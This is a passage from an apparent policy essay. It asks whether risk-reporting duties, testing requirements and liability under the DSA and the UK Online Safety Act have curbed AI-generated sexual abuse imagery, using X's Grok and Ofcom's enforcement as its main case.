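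Independent auditors have less reason to avoid bad news, but their findings only help if someone acts on them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

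The remaining option is liability for not testing. If courts treated skipping an abuse test as seriously as a known failure, the company in the first row of the table would face $50 million in damages and an expected cost of $10 million. Even the company that could only halve its risk would then do better by testing. Liability lets companies choose how to test, but it works only if victims can find out which product made a picture and can afford to sue.

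The most promising way to prevent sexual abuse seems to be to require testing and give companies limited legal protection for failures they fix. A testing requirement alone would encourage weak tests, and companies that don't want to find failures would not start testing just because they were offered protection.

### Have these duties changed anything?

The clearest change so far is in what companies write in their reports. Scott and Jahangir found that most platforms' DSA reports in 2025 described AI as an emerging threat, whereas the 2026 reports cover generative AI across all kinds of harm. X now acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it describes this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere, which is odd after the Grok scandal. Scott and Jahangir also note that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

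There is better evidence that enforcement changes products after launch. During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, a problem not directly related to Grok, and X fixed it immediately. By January 2026, Ofcom had also reported that its enforcement had led pornography providers to introduce age checks, and had led services used to share CSAM to start checking uploads against known abuse images.

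The timing of the Grok repairs is also consistent with xAI responding to regulatory pressure. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and xAI introduced its first block on 8 January. A wider block followed on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its formal case. But public anger was growing over the same days and regulators elsewhere were also acting, so the repairs can't be credited to Ofcom alone.

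None of this shows that a duty to assess risks made a product safer before anyone used it. X was already subject to both the DSA and the Online Safety Act when it added the edit button, and neither law prevented the misuse that followed. The nudification ban may be more effective because it covers the product's behaviour as well as its documentation, but it had been in force for only three days by 5 December.
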